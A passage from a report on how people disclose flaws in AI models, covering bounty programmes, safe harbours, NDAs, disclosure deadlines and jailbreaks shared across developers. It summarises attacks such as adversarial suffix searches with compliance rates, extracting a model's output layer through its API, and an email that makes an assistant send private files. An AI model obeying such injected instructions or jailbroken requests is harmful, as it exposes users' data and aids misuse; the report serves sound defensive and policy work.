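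Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting buttons in Google's product. With the "thumbs-down", they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no receipt and could not track the complaint. A second button, for legal problems, led to a form with a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country and a notice that completing the form did not guarantee any action.

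Google is quoted as saying that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer for jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That is a reason not to promise a quick repair, but it does not explain the lack of an acknowledgement, since a company can log a report and notify the finder long before it knows how to fix the problem.

Established testers have more success reporting flaws, but their results vary. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on any given report. They have often had to use personal contacts on a company's staff to get a finding to the right team, and a student who discovers the same flaw probably has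 no such contacts.

Both authors have an interest in what they propose. They call for paid, year-round disclosure programmes and an independent clearinghouse for reports, both of which could benefit people who find jailbreaks for a living. But Gleave is criticising companies that FAR.AI works with, which gives him a reason to be careful.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents confirm Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that the companies' public bounties exclude jailbreaks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has no safe way to tell developers about a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, and Anthropic's help index, *Safeguards*, lists the form. It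 is harder to say whether the form is safe for the finder, because Anthropic's introduction to it mentions neither a reply nor legal protection.

### Does fear of liability keep companies quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may have a legal motive for silence like xAI's. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and proof that it knew of the danger helps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that the prospect of such proof being used against developers can deter them from documenting their models' risks. On this argument, a company that replies to confirm a jailbreak creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to reply.

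Some cite SB 3444 as evidence that developers worry about liability. The bill would limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 but later retreated after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

This evidence is indirect. It shows that one developer wanted less exposure to lawsuits, as most companies do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no case in which lawyers told staff to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. An understaffed safety team would also fail to answer reports. Ignoring them may not be a good legal strategy either, because the finder keeps a copy of the email, which a plaintiff could use to show that the company was warned and did nothing.

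The argument does identify a drawback of acknowledging reports, one that software companies have mostly come to accept. As a modest remedy, a developer can confirm that it has received a report and give it a tracking number without yet conceding that the flaw is real or serious. The finder then knows that a person has the report.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

Researchers can only find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests, and a developer can close a violator's account or take legal action. Other common terms hinder more ordinary research. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, note that bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" can deter researchers when companies interpret them broadly. Running one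 email 40 times with a script could count as automatic data collection.

Researchers worry about their accounts and careers as well as lawsuits. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said some fear losing access to a company's models, which has happened in many cases, or hurting their chances of a job there. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models on which others build products) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

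The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research that follows its rules. Actual promises are often narrower. Anthropic promises in its bounty rules not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy, but it does not mention keeping their accounts open there. It also reserves the "sole determination" of who qualifies, although it generally presumes good faith in people who follow its guidelines. Those guidelines exclude anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions.

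Anthropic's rules are poorly suited to flaws in models. Jailbreaks are out of scope for the programme, yet the same policy invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour protects those who do. The guidelines tell researchers to exploit a vulnerability no further than "minimally required" to prove that it exists. A researcher could reasonably argue that 40 runs were the minimum needed to support a claim about a model, but Anthropic makes the final decision. The ban on retaining collected data, apparently meant to protect customers' information, is also hard to reconcile with the need to keep complete transcripts.

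HackerOne, the company that hosts Anthropic's bounty, has written a standard text for AI research that deals with several of these problems. It appeared in January 2026, and any organisation that runs a programme on the platform can adopt it. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the adopting company makes three promises:

- It exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis".
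- It will not sue or report the researcher, even for getting past technical measures that protect the system.
- If someone else sues, it will take steps, at the researcher's request, to make known that the research was in good faith.

This text defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. "Unintended outcome" is broad enough to include problems that aren't security faults, such as a biased hiring recommendation. The definition may exclude withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competing product.

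Jailbreak researchers need the exemption from terms of service more than any other part. The text does not mention accounts, but a company that closed a researcher's account for breaking a term would have trouble explaining why the exemption did not apply. HackerOne adds in its guidance that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection afterwards, which is much more generous than "sole determination".

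The standard text still leaves gaps. A company has to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the text does not widen the scope of a bounty, so a company can protect jailbreak research and still decline to pay for it. HackerOne (2026) stated at the launch that the text covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the maker of the email assistant rents its model from another developer, it can authorise tests of its own product but cannot stop that developer from closing the researcher's account or suing her, so she would need a promise from each company.

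Finders can slightly reduce the remaining risk by asking before they test whether their planned research is acceptable and getting the answer in writing. Anthropic and HackerOne both invite such questions. The report should come without conditions. Anthropic requires this for its safe harbour, and OpenAI asks for it when people report security incidents. Finders can say when they hope to publish, but they should not withhold the details until they are paid.

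### Computer-crime and copyright law in 2026

A safe harbour is valuable because the law offers AI researchers little certainty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* identifies two US statutes that companies could use against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to a computer, and both prosecutors and companies can invoke it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that a safety filter is one of these measures, which is why HackerOne's text specifically mentions bypassing them.

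In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors and does not bind courts, state authorities or companies that sue. Congress had made no progress on changing the act by May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io.

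The policy may not cover all AI research either, as Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Her company had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI, and she said that without it the industry needed to do the groundwork itself. The email researcher is probably covered, because an outsider who can make an assistant send out private files has clearly found a security problem. Someone who tests whether a chatbot favours one ethnic group would find it harder to argue that the work is security research.

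The copyright rules will not change soon. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201 every three years, and those it has granted let security researchers test protected systems within limits. HackerOne has supported a further exemption for good-faith AI research. *Policy Pulse* predicts that the next round will start in October 2027 and that researchers will then ask for an exemption covering the trustworthiness of AI.

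Britain gives researchers less legal protection. *Policy Pulse* reports that the country's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 still contains no statutory defence for security researchers, despite a long campaign for one. A British researcher who tests an American model may need to consider both countries' laws, and a developer's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors in either country.

### Non-disclosure agreements

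A finder who joins a private bounty gets a clear invitation to test and a chance of payment, but gives up most of her freedom to talk about the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications under an NDA, and its successor also requires one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote its terms, Anthropic's private programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks or vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

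There is a good case for some of this secrecy. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the developer fixes it gives attackers a working tool, and the answers it produced can be even more dangerous. Blocking the jailbreak may make the prompt useless, but accurate instructions for a chemical weapon will still work. A fixed disclosure deadline, such as 90 days, makes no sense for such material.

The NDAs go further than this reasoning requires. They cover whether somebody found a jailbreak, how serious it was and how long the developer took to respond, even after the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this prevents policymakers and the public from judging the extent of the risk or how quickly companies deal with it. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, but the testers cannot respond without permission.

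The agreements may also prevent participants from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether a participant may tell a rival company that her jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's public bounty explicitly permits such reports for ordinary security flaws, so the stricter terms apply to the findings where a delay could matter most. Anyone who already has a jailbreak should read the agreement before submitting the jailbreak.

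Some capable people refuse to sign an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would accept one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote users of the forum Hacker News who objected to OpenAI's terms, one of whom said that the bounty matched their interests but that an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from forum comments how many skilled testers stay away, but a jailbreaker who rejects the NDA may post the method on social media, as many already do. The NDA would then have led to less secrecy than a milder agreement.

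Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but narrowing them so that they still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could also notify governments and other affected developers without asking permission. For example, a participant could then publish that she had found a universal jailbreak for a named model in March, that it defeated the safeguards on most of the biological questions she tried, and that the developer blocked it in May. These details would help people decide how far to trust the developer's safeguards while giving attackers little help.

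The difficult part is defining "general terms". A skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from the name of the technique alone, particularly if the repair was shallow and a small variation still works. A workable agreement would have to specify which details count as part of the method and give the developer a short, fixed time to object to a draft. Without that time limit, a right to review publications could still let the developer block them indefinitely.

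Developers have shown they can work with less secrecy. Anthropic accepts cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 from anyone, without an NDA. In May 2026 it also relaxed the rules of Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use its Mythos model to look for software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reported that partners, who previously had to keep their findings inside the project, could now share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Those findings concern other people's software, so Anthropic has less to lose when they become public than when someone publishes a flaw in Claude.

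## Choosing when to publish

Finders who have not signed a nondisclosure agreement can decide when to publish. Many start from a 90-day window because security researchers use one for software. Those researchers chose 90 days to put steady pressure on software makers, so the window isn't based on how long it takes to fix a model.

### Where 45 and 90 days come from

The 45-day window is the older of the two. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that it would publish every vulnerability it received, whether or not a patch existed, 45 days after the first report. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would keep withholding exploits, working code that shows how to attack a flaw.

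CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day rule. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough target for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also opposes keeping flaws secret, because finders who see no responsible disclosure often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

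Google adopted deadlines after its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. The team has applied a 90-day deadline since its early days. Google (2015) called this a middle course, since CERT/CC allowed 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, allowed 120. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

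The case for a deadline depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If only the finder and the vendor knew, the vendor could take its time fixing it. But Project Zero repeatedly learned that attackers had found the same bugs, so each month of delay left users exposed to attack. Vendors have other work for their engineers, and a public date gives them more reason not to put off the repair.

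Until 2020, Project Zero could publish as soon as a patch appeared. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which it would wait the full 90 days even if the vendor released a patch sooner. He complained that vendors were "papering over the cracks" instead of addressing root causes, and worried that pressure for speed made this worse. Willis (2021) gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. He expected to shorten both periods in 2022, but the "90+30" rule lasted until November 2026.

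### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

In 2010, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, a study of how disclosure affects the speed of patches. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran a public vulnerability database, and compared public flaws with those still secret. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor without a patch almost two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

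If vendors each have a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day, half will have released one after 69 days. If the daily chance rises to 2.5%, that takes 28 days. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

Nobody randomly assigned flaws to be public or secret, so some of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that becomes public. The researchers released data from 2001 to 2003, and The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots how many of the flaws remained unpatched over time.

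The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is a threat to publish. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, tested the threat. In August 2010, ZDI gave vendors six months where previously it had set no limit. McQueen and colleagues took the flaws that ZDI reported during an 87-day period before the change and compared them with those from the 87 days after it:

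| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Average time to announcement | 189 days | 122 days |
| Took longer than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

So vendors became faster, but more users learned of flaws they could not yet patch. The comparison has no control group, and Google and the security company Rapid7 announced their own 60-day limits in the same year, so ZDI's rule may not be the only reason vendors became faster. McQueen and colleagues also doubted that 45 or 60 days was practical at the time. In a larger set of 473 ZDI flaws, vendors had dealt with only about 15% within 45 days.

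Project Zero's own figures look better. Google reported in February 2015 that vendors had met the deadline for 95% of the 73 bugs filed and fixed since the previous October. But that figure excluded bugs still awaiting a fix, and any bug filed after mid-November and fixed by then was automatically on time because 90 days had not yet passed. The figures for February 2015 to July 2025 are more informative. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

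These results support having some deadline, but they provide much less evidence about its length or exact terms. Project Zero switched to a full 90 days in 2020, hoping vendors would finish early to give users more time. Willis saw no significant change in how fast vendors wrote patches. None of this evidence concerns trained models.

### AI and the 90-day norm

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of making it. The announcements would name the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis wanted companies that build on other companies' components to know that a fix was coming. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, joined the trial.

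The larger change came on 13 November 2026, when Project Zero ended the extra 30 days and announced that it would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, fixed or not (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). The window will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic cut its window for flaws it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new limits cover reports made from 1 January 2027.

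Both organisations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for long. If one model can find a bug, another probably will too, and Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries. Silvanovich adds that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the 30 days for installing patches gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Her team finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate over each one, so under the new rule, publication doesn't depend on agreement about whether a bug is fixed.

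Silvanovich reports vendors' objection that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. It might also lead vendors to repair bugs with a deadline before worse bugs without one, or to give up on a deadline they could not meet. She answers these objections with the gradual schedule. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a standard, and it has some trouble keeping to its existing limit. More than 90 days after reporting some serious flaws, it had not published them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

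OpenAI has put more emphasis on who learns of a flaw first. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, Zorz (2026) describes a plan drawn from the case of PHP, a widely used programming language. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before the public does.

These changes apply to software bugs, including those that AI finds. Anthropic's 30-day period does not apply to jailbreaks of Claude, which can stay secret indefinitely under its private bounty. But the argument about rediscovery does apply to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Attackers can do the same, so keeping jailbreaks secret for a long time protects the public less than it seems to.

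The argument for giving users time to install patches applies less well to AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for everyone at once, so its users don't need an extra month to install anything. People who have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, may never replace their copies, however long the disclosure window is.

### How academics carried the window over to models

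Machine-learning researchers used to publish attacks without warning, but they began to notify developers first as their targets became commercial products. In November 2023, for example, a group that had made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data published its method after giving OpenAI 90 days' notice, citing Project Zero's policy as the standard.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, is a fuller example, and the source of the flaw in the FLARE-AI sample report. The attack recovered part of a model that its owner had kept secret. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers, g, by a large table W to get a score for each of the words and word fragments it knows:

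scores = W × g

A model's vocabulary may contain 50,000 fragments or more, but its width, h, is at most a few thousand in the models concerned. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W, whatever the prompt. Anyone who collects enough complete lists can therefore find h by counting how many are independent of each other. The same calculation recovers W, apart from a choice of coordinates.

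The researchers did this through the ordinary programming interfaces, which revealed some scores and let customers adjust them. They asked OpenAI for permission to extract the last layers of two of its models, ada and babbage. The extraction cost less than $20 and showed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, so it presumably gave permission, and the extraction took place, before then.

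They then told every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on those. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The paper suggested several such changes, including preventing customers from adjusting scores and reading them in the same request. The paper appeared on 11 March 2024. If the extraction took place before the two models were retired, OpenAI had known of the attack for at least nine weeks by then.

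"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes its attack in full but, at OpenAI's request, omits the width (hidden dimension) of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers had found this number and estimated that extracting the model's entire output projection matrix would cost under $2,000. Omitting the width seems sensible, because readers could judge the attack without it.

This flaw was unusually easy to disclose. The developers could repair it by changing an interface, without retraining a model, and nobody could use the information it revealed to poison people. The repair was only partial, since the paper includes slower attacks that need less information. But people who steal a model usually want to save money, so making the theft much more expensive removes most of the reason for it. A higher price would do far less to deter a terrorist with a working jailbreak.

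Academic custom on disclosure is stronger than the written rules. For *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, Koch, Hartung and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most set no specific disclosure requirements. The NDSS conference asks authors who report a potentially serious vulnerability to discuss their plan for disclosure, while the privacy conference PETS never mentions disclosure. For 2026, ACM CCS suggests disclosure as one way to reduce harm, and USENIX Security asks for an analysis of everyone the research might affect.

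Koch and colleagues then checked papers on research that had set out to find problems. Sixteen of 23 security papers reported telling those responsible, but only 4 of 19 privacy papers did. The sample is small, and some authors may have sent a warning without mentioning it, but the gap matters for AI because many model flaws resemble the privacy cases. Biased hiring advice from a chatbot, for example, is not a "vulnerability" in the usual sense, so a conference rule about vulnerabilities may not require a researcher to warn anyone before publishing.

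### The choices

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish on a fixed date | The developer cannot stall, and everyone can plan | The date may arrive before a repair |
| Wait for a repair | Attackers get no help while the flaw is open | The developer controls the date and may never finish |
| Publish at once | Users hear immediately, and the developer has to act | Attackers hear just as soon |
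| Publish the finding without the working prompt | The public learns of the risk, and attackers have to redo the work | Outsiders cannot check the claim, and a description may be enough for an expert |
| Withhold it | Attackers learn nothing from the finder | Nobody is under pressure to repair a flaw that others may find |

Project Zero defends fixed disclosure dates for software partly by arguing that publishing a few unrepaired bugs gives attackers little real help. A typical report covers only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another bug. Silvanovich's account of AI weakens this argument for software, since exploits now take less skill. The argument never fit jailbreaks well, because the prompt is often the whole attack and anyone can use it by copying and pasting.

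Publishing a jailbreak also does less to protect potential victims than publishing a software bug. A company that learns of a bug in a photo program it uses can switch the program off until a patch arrives, but people whom someone might poison with a jailbroken model's help can't protect themselves this way. Publishing a jailbreak can still put pressure on the developer, inform governments and teach other researchers, but most of these benefits don't require releasing the exact prompt.

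No developer can yet rule out prompt injection, so waiting for a complete repair to the email assistant that sometimes obeys hidden instructions could delay publication forever. A fixed publication date works better if it sets a deadline for reducing the damage, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends an attachment. The finder could give the developer 90 days, grant one extension for a stated reason, and then publish the attack's success rate, the remaining risk and the settings that users should change. Publishing on the first day would warn users sooner, but an attacker could copy the malicious email before the developer had added the confirmation step. Withholding the finding would be worse, since people would go on giving the assistant access to their private files.

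The developer may also refuse to repair the flaw. Project Zero then publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a vendor who sees no security problem has no reason to want secrecy. That rule is fair for the email assistant but would be dangerous for a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions. A developer might reject a report of such a jailbreak merely because its programme excludes jailbreaks.

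Once a working jailbreak is on social media, staying silent for 90 days mostly keeps the news from people who would not misuse it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for releasing the team's details as soon as somebody else has made the flaw public. If attackers are using a flaw that is not yet public, the deadline is seven days, as it is at Anthropic. A finder who sees a jailbreak circulating should send it to the developer the same day and can publish a warning that names the affected models, but has little reason to repeat the prompt. A jailbreak that 50 people have seen in a chat group is not yet effectively public, and an article that includes the prompt could spread it to 50,000.

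**A flaw with catastrophic potential.** A fixed publication date is unsuitable for a powerful jailbreak, since it may arrive before the developer has blocked the prompt. The finder has to consider the likely harm as well as the chance that attackers will discover the flaw, and publishing the prompt makes discovery certain. Silvanovich objects to letting severity decide the date, correctly pointing out that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, but this addresses only the chance of discovery. Project Zero itself allows exceptions when a delay would help prevent harm on a very large scale. It has granted them five times in 12 years, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

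The parts of the finding should be treated separately. The weapons instructions should stay secret permanently, and the prompt should stay secret at least until a repair has survived serious attempts to get around it. The need to keep these secret does not justify hiding the jailbreak's existence for years. The time limit in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for narrower NDAs is essential, because without it a developer could prevent publication by never repairing the flaw.

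### The jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator withheld

In July 2026, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak that supposedly worked on every leading model, but withheld the prompt. Pliny is best known for posting jailbreaks openly, often soon after a model's release. Withholding the prompt was the safer choice for a flaw that broad, because attackers could have kept using a published prompt on at least one leading model until every developer had fixed the flaw.

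But when an announcement leaves out the prompt, the public has to take much of the claim on trust. "Works on every leading model" could mean that the prompt succeeded once on each model with a mild question, or nearly every time with the most dangerous ones. A developer that has not received the prompt cannot test it, so it can neither fix the flaw nor show that the claim is exaggerated.

Announcing that a flaw exists can have consequences even without details. Willis hoped in 2025 that the mere existence of a vulnerability would no longer surprise or alarm people. In 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government had access to Claude Fable 5 shut down within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks. A false or inflated claim could therefore do real damage to a developer, and even an accurate one should be backed by more than the finder's reputation.

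A finder can support her claim without releasing the prompt. She can follow Project Zero's example and state which models she tested, when she told each developer and when she plans to say more. She can let an independent tester run the prompt and confirm its success rate. She can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct a long text. If she later releases the prompt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she had the prompt on the day of the announcement. The hash does not show that the prompt worked, so she still needs the independent test.

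## Reporting a flaw that several developers share

A transferable flaw is one that appears in models from more than one developer. Pliny's jailbreak, if it worked as announced, affected models from every leading developer at the same time. Whoever finds such a flaw has to work out which companies to warn, and what to do if one fixes it months before the others.

### Why rival models share flaws

Some flaws are shared because many products run on the same model. The maker of an email assistant may rent its model from a larger developer that also supplies hundreds of other companies, and a flaw in the model can reach all their customers. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build on a model without telling the public, so nobody has a full list of whom to warn.

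Flaws also transfer between models that different companies trained separately, which is more surprising. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where a pattern of tiny changes that fools one model often fools others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses one theory, that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile cues. For example, a classifier might recognise cats partly by a fine texture that people never notice. Because the texture does appear with cats in the training pictures, any well-trained model is likely to learn it, and an attacker who alters the texture can fool all the models that rely on it.

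Models can also inherit weaknesses from each other. Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on Vicuna, a small open model, worked especially well on OpenAI's models. They suspected the reason was that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, but they did not test this by training similar copies of other companies' models. They also observed that developers mostly train models to resist tricks that people write by hand, which may leave the models with similar gaps against automated attacks.

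### What sharing does to disclosure

Longpre and colleagues found that developers rarely pass reports on to competitors, so a report to one developer leaves the others' users exposed. Someone who finds a flaw may not know that it affects other models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the institute that houses CERT/CC says that a person who spots a problem in one system does not usually check every other vendor for the same weakness.

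The researcher with the email assistant could check whether rival assistants share the flaw by sending her message to test accounts on them. One success shows that a rival has the flaw, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the message worked 15% of the time, as in her own tests, 20 attempts would all fail about 4% of the time. Testing each rival also puts her under another company's terms of service, so she may prefer to give her results to a coordinator and let it do the checking.

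A repair by one company can also expose the others, much as a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers have less to study when a developer keeps its model on its own computers, but they may still notice the repair. For example, when OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to hinder the theft of part of a model, customers who used the affected features could see the change. A developer may also announce a repair and credit the finder. Anyone who guesses which flaw was repaired can then try the attack on competitors that have not fixed it.

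A finder should therefore tell all the affected developers on the same day, propose one publication date and ask them not to announce their fixes before then. But CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely with more parties and longer secrecy, and cases with more parties also tend to take longer. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw before publication, the chance of a leak is 2% with one company and about 15% with eight. If the flaw is a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, the finder can limit the damage from a leak by sending the prompt without the model's answers.

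### The transferable attack of 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote a program to search for strings of characters that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The search required access to a model's weights, so they ran it on small open models. They then added the resulting strings to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Request alone | Request with attack strings |
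|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The right-hand column counts a success if any of several strings worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also looked at eight answers per attempt, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the others. Claude 2 resisted the attacks much better than the rest, but the researchers sometimes got past its defences by adding a step written by hand.

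The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the method, the code and some of the strings. They do not say how much notice they gave. They argued that the techniques were simple and resembled earlier work, that any dedicated team would find them, and that people were already circulating many handmade jailbreaks. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

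On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues predicted that some of the published strings would stop working after a time. Willison reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that at least one still worked on ChatGPT soon after the paper appeared. Blocking that string would have done little to fix the flaw, since the program could produce a practically unlimited supply of others. The wider weakness lasted. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method and achieved success rates of 48% to 90% on newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

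The researchers also tested models, such as Falcon and ChatGLM, from developers that the paper does not mention warning. Publishing the attack in full at least alerted those developers, which a private report to the four companies on the researchers' list would not have done. That tradeoff was reasonable in 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could do limited harm, but it would be much harder to justify for a method that gets weapons instructions out of today's models.

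### CERT/CC and the jailbreaks in eight chatbots

CERT/CC can take over contacting developers. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if a vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix if necessary, and helps it notify companies that build on its product. CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft of its public note, typically one or two weeks before publication. If a vendor does not reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

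The institute has also developed a protocol for disclosures that involve many parties, which Householder (2022) set out in *Designing Vultron*. In 2023 it created a team for security incidents involving AI, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows the process applied to two jailbreaks that each worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuzsmar reported one that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, but thought that their reach across so many products raised the risk.

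CERT/CC gave the companies different amounts of notice. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft. If X had needed the usual 45 days, CERT/CC would have had to either publish while Grok's users were still exposed or make everyone else wait.

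A reader of the note cannot tell which chatbots were fixed. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement and recorded that it had received none from the other six companies. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its system's architecture. CERT/CC's entry for DeepSeek marks it as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, but the note's main text lists it among the affected products.

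The note was still useful because the public learned that the weakness was common to most of the industry, and the finders did not have to deal with seven companies themselves. It also shows that CERT/CC will handle jailbreaks, which most developers' programmes exclude. Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak in one company's model. Even so, Longpre and colleagues conclude that people who report AI flaws do not yet make full use of CERT/CC and similar bodies.

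### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The information can include jailbreaks.

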